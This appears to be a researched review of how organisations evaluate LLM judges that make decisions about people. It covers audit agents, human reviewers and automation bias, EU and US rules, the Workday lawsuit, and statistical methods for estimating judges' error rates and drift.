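A second reviewer can only catch errors in cases it reaches. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested this in a simulated disaster with too few hospital beds. Paired patients had identical medical details but differed in nationality, religion, body type or a sign of social status. In one version, a single call to GPT-4o mini assessed the patient, allocated a bed and audited its own decision. In the other, a separate call to the same model did each job.

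The audit stage did not measurably reduce bias. The two patients in a pair received different outcomes in 6.9% of 1,152 pairs with the single call and 6.1% with separate roles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two setups did differ in how many of these unequal outcomes the auditor detected.

| Audit capacity | Unequal outcomes reviewed | Unequal outcomes left undetected |
|---|---|---|
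| Effectively unlimited | 100% | 18.4% |
| One review per time step, in order of arrival | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| One review per time step, highest risk first | 91.7% | 20.8% |

The overloaded auditor reviewed fewer cases but was about as good at recognising bias in the ones it reviewed. Giving priority to refusals and to explanations that mentioned a protected characteristic restored most of the lost coverage. The reduction in undetected cases was not statistically significant, because each row covers only a few dozen unequal outcomes.

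When the single call audited its own decisions, it flagged fewer than 1% of them for any of five kinds of problem. The separate auditor flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the problem. The study doesn't report how many of those flags were wrong, and an auditor that flags 62% of decisions would catch many biased ones by chance. The study also counts every difference within a pair as bias, including ordinary variation between calls. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so newer models may behave differently.

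### What a fair test would need

There is very little direct evidence on adversarial checkers for decisions about people. No published experiment appears to measure both the mistakes such a checker corrects and the correct verdicts it overturns when it reviews résumé verdicts, payment flags or support tickets. Gao and Jiang tested advocates on résumés but had no correct answers to compare the results against, and Torres and colleagues tested changed facts on synthetic alerts. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) tested whether a model could find invented claims in résumés. The model was right on 18 of 20 items, but only four items had no invented claims, and it wrongly flagged one of those.

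A fair test would include both right and wrong first verdicts and record whether the reviewer changed each one. For a fraud judge, it would also report false positives and misses separately and have every system flag the same number of cases, so that nobody mistakes a stricter threshold for better judgment.

A debate that uses nine calls should be compared with a single judge given the same budget, which could go towards longer reasoning, repeated verdicts or a more capable model. The budget should be measured in money or computation rather than calls, since one long call can use more of either than several short ones. Song matched the number of calls but not the money or computation they used, and even then the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest model.

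The test also needs many correct first verdicts. If a reviewer wrongly overturned none of 100 correct verdicts, its true rate of overturning them could still be about 3%. If the first judge is right 95% of the time, that rate would cancel the benefit of correcting half of the judge's mistakes.

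## Human reviewers and legal duties

Many organisations and lawmakers rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. But reviewers can accept wrong verdicts and overturn right ones. Researchers call the first tendency automation bias, which means relying too much on a system's output and discounting evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

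### Following biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues measured how much biased recommendations change people's choices. They recruited US adults online to screen résumés for 16 jobs and got usable data from 528 of them. Half of the jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants.

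Two of the applicants were White men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. Names and club memberships signalled their race, and earlier raters had scored their work histories as about equally good. The fifth applicant had experience in a different occupation. Anyone who did not choose this applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the recommendations, so no LLM judge read the files. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three older résumé-ranking models had favoured White applicants, or reversed them. For severe bias, the recommendations included both qualified applicants from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated share of rounds in which people chose two White applicants.

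| Recommendations shown | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants favoured 74–77% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| White applicants favoured 24–26% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, people's choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. With severe bias, they went against the recommended group in only 9% to 15% of rounds.

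Distrusting the system gave participants limited protection from its influence. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-White ones. Earlier hiring experience made no clear difference. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked race with social status, before screening applicants. They made less stereotypical choices than people who took it afterwards, by about 13% in some comparisons, but none of those comparisons was statistically significant, so the test is a weak remedy on this evidence.

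The experiment shows that bias can pass from a system to its users, but it does not show that people accept recommendations that contradict an applicant's file. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so a participant could reasonably use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The system never recommended the unqualified applicant, which would have been a harder test. Participants still chose that applicant in 15% of rounds, which the researchers excluded.

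Recruiters in another study corrected more of the bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores for more equal lists. Shortlists based on the software's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, compared with 0.791 when recruiters chose from those recommendations and 0.813 when they searched manually. Recruiter oversight therefore closed about 80% of the gap between the software and manual search. The paper suggests that recruiters may have been trying to increase diversity, consciously or not. The score measures the mix of people on a shortlist, not whether they were the best applicants.

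### Right and wrong overrides

There are few published figures on how often people override LLM judges' right and wrong verdicts on résumés, fraud flags and complaints, so most of the 2026 evidence comes from other tasks.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice (20.8% and 9.7% of all trials). They had some ability to tell the two apart, but correct advice was three times as common, so their final answers were right only about 64% of the time. At those override rates, human review would improve accuracy only if the system was right less than about 58% of the time.

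The system had made two assessments of each car, one from its photographs and one from its specifications, and some participants saw both. When the two agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate when the two disagreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions. A reviewer who learns that two LLM judges agree might be similarly reassured, even if both have made the same mistake.

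*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built from language models with 66 law students. A default judgment lets a creditor win because the person it sued did not respond. The assistant checked seven legal requirements and linked each recommendation to passages in the case file. The students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement with the assistant than without it, and they caught most of its mistakes.

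The links probably helped, because a student could check a recommendation without searching the whole file. But the comparison was with students who had no assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the links. The task also involved fairly definite questions, such as whether the file contained a signed declaration. Deciding whether someone deserves an interview is less clear-cut.

Escalation can send people the cases where a model's advice is least useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 test questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

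Overriding more often isn't necessarily better in hiring either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions tended to get worse results from the people they hired. This finding is a correlation, and the study predates LLM judges.

### What the reviewer sees and can do

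If a reviewer records a decision before seeing the model's verdict, the verdict can't influence that decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people AI advice with combining independent human and AI judgments, and its subtitle reports that the independent method "boosts human-AI accuracy". Recording the first decision also lets an organisation measure overreliance. It can take the cases where the reviewer initially disagreed with the model and count how often the reviewer switched when the model was right and when it was wrong. Without that record, the organisation can't distinguish a reviewer who independently reached the model's conclusion from one who simply accepted its verdict.

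Reviewers often have little time for independent review. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers' own trained assistants took 14.1 minutes. At that pace, reviewing the court's roughly 30,000 requests a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000. The researchers also audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted after manual review, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have been for less money and 32% needed corrections before judgment. Rushed reviewers can miss many errors even when no model influences them.

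Reviewing the bank's 585 flagged payments would take 39 hours at four minutes each, or 117 hours at the 12 minutes that TikTok Pay's reviewers needed per case. An analyst or a second model that sees only those payments can't find the frauds that the judge missed. Recruiters have the same problem with wrongly rejected applicants if they see only the people a judge advanced. Even with access to the other files, reviewers may miss these errors because people tend to overlook problems that an automated system has not flagged, so someone has to be assigned to review a sample of closed cases.

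Reversing a verdict also has to be practical. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A bank creates a similar obstacle if it requires a written justification to clear a flag but only a click to confirm it. Reviewers also need the authority to change the verdict before the software acts, because unblocking a card the next day doesn't help a customer who has already left the shop.

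### European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so an LLM judge that only flags suspicious payments would usually fall outside it.

The European Union's high-risk rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which might include replacing the underlying language model. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

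The EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 14 requires a design that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias and lets them disregard, override or reverse the output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into practical questions, such as whether a recruiter can adjust a ranking and how the employer logs each reversal.

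Allowing reviewers to override a system is a weak safeguard if they seldom do so well. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues could reject every recommendation, but their choices mostly reproduced the bias in the recommendations. An employer would need to measure what its reviewers do, as well as show that they can override the software.

The 2026 regulation also makes some bias tests easier. It extends the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A bank might be able to use this provision to compare its fraud judge's false positive rates between ethnic groups.

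A separate rule, Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, applies to banks' decisions about customers from July 2027. As Huyut quotes it, automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce checks on one, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. Confirming every verdict without reading the file is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention. It is less clear whether dismissing a single sanctions alert counts as a decision to keep the customer.

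### American rules

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Auditors compare selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, such as the 0.8 used in the four-fifths rule, and it doesn't require auditors to measure how often the tool is wrong.

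The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters formally make the final choice might therefore decide that it needs no audit, even if those recruiters nearly always follow the tool.

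State rules take different approaches:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in hiring in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Employers must also disclose that they use it.
- California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring decisions. They make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a claim.
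- California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, set a January 2027 deadline for businesses that make significant decisions about people, including hiring and lending decisions, without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and change the decision.

California's privacy definition comes closest of these to what the experiments suggest a reviewer needs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* likewise treats human review as weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

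### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

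The court ruled in 2024 that Workday could, in principle, be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 it provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over whom the system had allegedly screened out since September 2020. Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further discrimination claims. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd", because it would expose the California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

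These rulings decide which claims can go forward. They do not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or made inaccurate recommendations. Nor do they establish that the tools were LLM judges, and the period in dispute began two years before ChatGPT appeared. The case could affect companies that sell such judges, because it tests whether a vendor shares liability with the employer that makes the final decision.

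## Estimating the error rate of a judge in use

A published test shows how well a judge did on the researchers' cases, but an organisation needs to know how well the judge does on the organisation's own files, where nobody has marked the right answers. The organisation always knows what share of cases the judge flags, but this can differ greatly from the share that should be flagged.

### From the flagged share to the true share

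Some flags fall on truly positive cases and others on truly negative ones, so

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an insurer's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and flags 36% of claims as fraudulent. The true share of fraudulent claims is (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 10%. As a check, if 100 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, the judge flags 90 of them and 270 of the 900 honest ones, for a total of 360, or 36%.

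The formula corrects only the total, so the insurer learns that about 270 of its 360 flags are wrong, but not which ones. Someone still needs to review the flagged files to identify the honest claimants.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The correction matters most when the flagged share is low. With this judge's sensitivity and specificity, it lowers a raw share of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw share of 20%.

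### Measuring the two rates

To use the formula, the organisation has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025, do this with a calibration set, which is a set of cases that people label and the judge also assesses. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed them, which may have biased the human answers towards the judge's.

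The calibration set can contain a larger share of positive cases than live traffic does, because the formula uses only the two error rates from it. But the judge must have the same error rates on both.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how uncertain the corrected share is. Let *p* be the flagged share among *n* judged cases and *θ* the corrected share. The calibration set has *m*₁ positive and *m*₀ negative cases. The variance is approximately

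[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Judging more files shrinks only the first term, so the other two set a limit that only more human labels can lower.

In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled cases give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. For the insurer's 10%, the paper's full method gives an interval from 0% to about 22% with 100 labelled cases of each kind, however many claims the judge assesses. Dividing the 200 labels more efficiently, with about three honest claims for each fraudulent one, lowers the upper end only to about 20%.

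Sometimes the organisation can get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and having people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge's results. With GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark, correction could be more precise.

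When an event is rare, checking a random sample usually gives a more precise estimate of its rate than correcting the share of cases the judge flags. Suppose a bank's judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of payments are fraudulent. If investigators established the truth about 2,000 random payments, they could estimate the fraud rate directly to within about 0.4 percentage points. If they used the same 2,000 labels to correct the judge's flagged share, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

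The correction is unreliable here because a small error in the specificity estimate can shift the result by more than the fraud rate itself. The bank's judge flags 5.85% of payments. If the bank estimated specificity at 96% instead of 95%, it would calculate a fraud rate of 2.2%, and at 94% it would calculate a negative rate. In the recommender study, a specificity estimate based on only three labelled cases made three of four corrected rates negative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore plans its labelling around the number of negative cases.

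The formula cannot give a useful estimate when a judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI system that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes. An organisation therefore has to measure errors in the final action as well as in the judge's answer.

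### When the correction points the wrong way

The denominator of the formula is known as Youden's *J*:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

*J* equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that flags positive and negative cases at the same rate has a *J* of 0. The correction divides by *J*, so it multiplies errors in the flagged share by 1/*J*. The table applies this to the two invented judges and to two models that Lin and colleagues tested on real card orders.

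| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | *J* | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's judge | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Insurer's judge | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past orders | 42.5% | 10.0% | 0.33 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 27.6% | 0.01 | about 70 |

For GPT-4.1, the correction would be useless.

Comparing two models is riskier than estimating the accuracy of one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade the reasoning of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the judge's raw verdicts and 33.0 points less accurate after correction (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3).

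Fiedler had measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them for both models, to imitate a company that saves money by reusing old labels. But *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. When two groups share the same rates, the corrected difference is simply

(flagged share of A − flagged share of B) ÷ *J*

When *J* is positive, this correction makes the raw difference larger but cannot change its sign, so if the raw difference has the wrong sign, the corrected one does too.

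The same mistake could make a group of customers look dishonest. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent among both recent immigrants and everyone else, and the bank's judge catches 90% of fraud in each group but wrongly flags immigrants more often.

| | Recent immigrants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| True fraud share | 1% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 3.2% |
| Flagged share | 12.8% | 4.1% |
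| Corrected with the overall specificity of 95% | 9.2% | −1.1% |
| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 1% | 1% |

The negative figure would alert the bank to a problem, but with slightly different rates both results could look plausible.

Separate rates remove this bias but need more labels. In the biology test, separate corrections gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the true share in a labelled sample of each group and uses the judge only to adjust it:

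estimate = labelled true share + *λ* × (flagged share of all cases − flagged share of labelled cases)

The weight *λ* falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. For organisations with few labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range while estimating the true share. This introduces some bias but makes the result steadier.

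Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group and the difference between groups, both with confidence intervals. A large difference rules out using the same error rates for the groups, but a small one doesn't make it safe to do so. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, although the two were almost equally accurate.

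### Outcomes that never appear

All these methods need some cases with known answers, but the judge's own decisions can keep those answers from being known. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. If a bank blocks a payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute, so the usual evidence of fraud is missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in loans, school admissions and bail.

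| Decision | Outcomes the organisation sees | What it can count | What it can't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Performance of people it hired | Applicants wrongly advanced | Applicants wrongly rejected |
| Card payments | Disputes over payments it let through | Missed frauds | Honest payments wrongly blocked |

The bank can't calculate sensitivity either. It knows how many frauds it missed but not how many it caught, and sensitivity needs both.

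Testing only on accepted people can give misleading results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly notes that fairness measures calculated only on accepted people miss differences among rejected people.

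Sometimes the missing answer can be found. A bank can call the customer whose payment it blocked, and a compliance officer can compare a customer's passport with the sanctions list. But review can't reveal an applicant's performance in a job they never got, because there was no performance to measure.

#### Reviewing cases that were not flagged

Where cases have a correct answer, an organisation can look for misses by having people review a random sample of unflagged cases. This is slow when misses are rare. The bank's 9,415 unflagged payments contain 10 frauds, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Reviewing the sample would take about 67 hours at four minutes per payment.

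The bank can sample more heavily where it expects errors, as long as it weights the cases to correct for this, as Nitarach and colleagues did with honest transfers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 texts. The review includes texts the judge had discarded and favours newer material, where the judge's errors are most likely to change.

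#### Letting some flagged cases through

The organisation has to reverse some decisions at random to learn the outcomes those decisions would otherwise prevent. Manapat explains this method with invented figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an older talk about conventional fraud models at the payment company Stripe. A model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with scores above 50. The company lets a random 5% of these through and waits to see which are disputed.

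| | Payments | Outcome known for | Frauds found | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each payment let through stands for 20, so the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. The model's sensitivity is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%, and its precision is 80%. It would also block about 20,000 honest payments, roughly 2% of all honest ones.

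In this example, the company lets 4,000 frauds through to get the estimate. Manapat suggests reducing the cost by letting through more of the payments just above the threshold and very few of those with the highest scores, then weighting each payment by one over its probability of getting through. A fraud team could also set a monthly limit on the losses. The results arrive late because disputes take time, and Manapat allowed about 60 days for them.

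The experiment would cost the bank less per payment because most of its judge's flags are wrong. Letting through 5% of the 585 flagged payments would spare about 25 honest customers and let through four or five frauds. But 29 payments are too few for a useful estimate, because the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points on a precision of 15%. The bank would have to repeat the experiment for months or let more payments through.

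An employer can estimate a judge's error rate by advancing a random sample of applicants regardless of score. A bank can't use this method on sanctions alerts, because serving a listed person is illegal.

#### Inferring the missing outcomes

Lenders sometimes use the records of applicants they accepted to estimate how similar applicants they rejected would have repaid, a method called reject inference. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that the method's assumptions hold only under narrow conditions. Another method compares decision-makers who see similar people but differ in strictness, since a lenient one accepts some people a strict one would reject. An organisation that applies one judge and one threshold to everyone has no differences in strictness to compare.

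### How many cases to label

Suppose a bank thinks its judge misses 2% of sanctioned customers and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If *r* is the miss rate and *d* the margin, the number of cases needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*²

which gives 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01², or about 753. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples this to about 3,010.

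All 753 cases have to be truly positive, because a miss is a positive case that the judge fails to flag. Finding them by labelling random cases takes much more work when positives are rare.

| Base rate | Random cases needed to find about 753 positives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7,530 |
| 1% | 75,300 |
| 0.1% | 753,000 |

To estimate the miss rate with less work, the bank can create test customers from the sanctions list, as Huyut did, or mix known cases into live traffic, much as Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to check their bias audit. However, the judge may miss real cases at a different rate from constructed ones. The bank can't take its positives from the judge's own flags, because the judge has by definition caught all of those.

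If the bank only needs to show that the miss rate is low, fewer cases may be enough. A judge that misses none of 150 positives probably has a true miss rate below 2%, because a judge with a 2% miss rate would get that result only about one time in 20. But a judge with a 0.5% miss rate would still fail this test about half the time by missing at least one positive.

An overall sample can hide a high miss rate in a small group. If 5% of the 753 positive cases involve people with names from a particular language, the group has about 38 cases. Even if the judge misses none of them, the true miss rate for that group could be more than 7%. To measure it within one percentage point, the bank needs about 753 positive cases from that group alone. It would have to find about 15,000 positives by random sampling to include that many, so sampling the group separately is more practical. The same applies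 to false positives, although honest customers are easier to find.

### After a model update

An update changes the judge, so error rates measured before it no longer apply. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open-weight models and their successors score machine-learning research proposals using the same prompt. They then compared which proposals each version would put in the top 30%.

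| Update | Share of the top 30% that changed | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | Became more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | Rose or fell depending on the proposal's quality |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 93% of proposals received the same score |

Some of this turnover would occur if the same version ran twice, but the Mistral result is too extreme for that to explain it. The new version still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed that its scores had collapsed. The scores did not collapse in the same way when it reviewed computer code, so an organisation has to test the update on its own task.

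The right response to an update depends on how the scores have changed. If every score has moved by a similar amount, a new threshold may be enough. If the cases now rank in a different order, the organisation has to score them again, because no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new order. If most cases get the same score, it should not use the update for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 test calls to tell which of these has happened. They set the limits for this test after seeing some of their data, but it gave the expected diagnosis on two later updates.

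Newer versions of a model aren't reliably better judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human essay scores more than Sonnet 4 did, but Sonnet 4.6 agreed less than Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases.

The organisation can sometimes measure a new version of the judge without new human labels, by running it on the existing calibration set and recalculating both rates. It should keep some of those cases out of prompt development, or the new prompt may fit them unusually well.

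Error rates can also change when the model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a judge can stop agreeing with people because users, policies or the mix of cases change. If a judge screens payments for fraud, a rise in flags could come from more fraud, a new kind of honest payment that the judge wrongly flags, or an unannounced update by the model's provider.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes using a fixed set of labelled cases to help tell whether the judge or the incoming cases have changed. Because the set stays the same, the judge has changed if its verdicts on those cases shift by more than the ordinary variation between runs. If those verdicts stay the same while the judge flags more live cases, the incoming cases have probably changed. The fixed set can't show how well the judge handles a new kind of fraud, so the organisation also needs fresh labelled cases.

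### Adjusting scores for different groups

If a judge returns a probability, the organisation can also try to correct individual scores. A judge is well calibrated if, among payments it scores at 70%, about 70% are fraudulent. But a judge can be well calibrated overall while 80% of these payments are fraudulent in one group and 60% in another. Group-wise calibration, or multicalibration, adjusts the scores so that they approximately match the actual rates within each group at each score level.

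*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) tests a way to correct the scores of judges that choose between two chatbot answers. A separate program is trained on human-labelled comparisons to detect when the judge is over- or underconfident, using the judge's score and a numerical representation of the answers. It then corrects the score without changing the judge's language model.

Across five datasets, calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for errors linked to answer order and about 60% for errors linked to answer length. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The program could find some groups by itself, but it did better when the researchers identified them.

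None of the paper's experiments judged files about people, where the method's limits matter more. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and the method may not protect groups that are missing from the labelled data. It can also reproduce biases in the human labels, and the paper warns that lower calibration error does not guarantee fairness. An employer would also face the missing-outcome problem, because it has performance records only for the people it hired. Grouping people by ethnicity or gender would mean collecting sensitive data and using it to adjust their scores, which could be unlawful.
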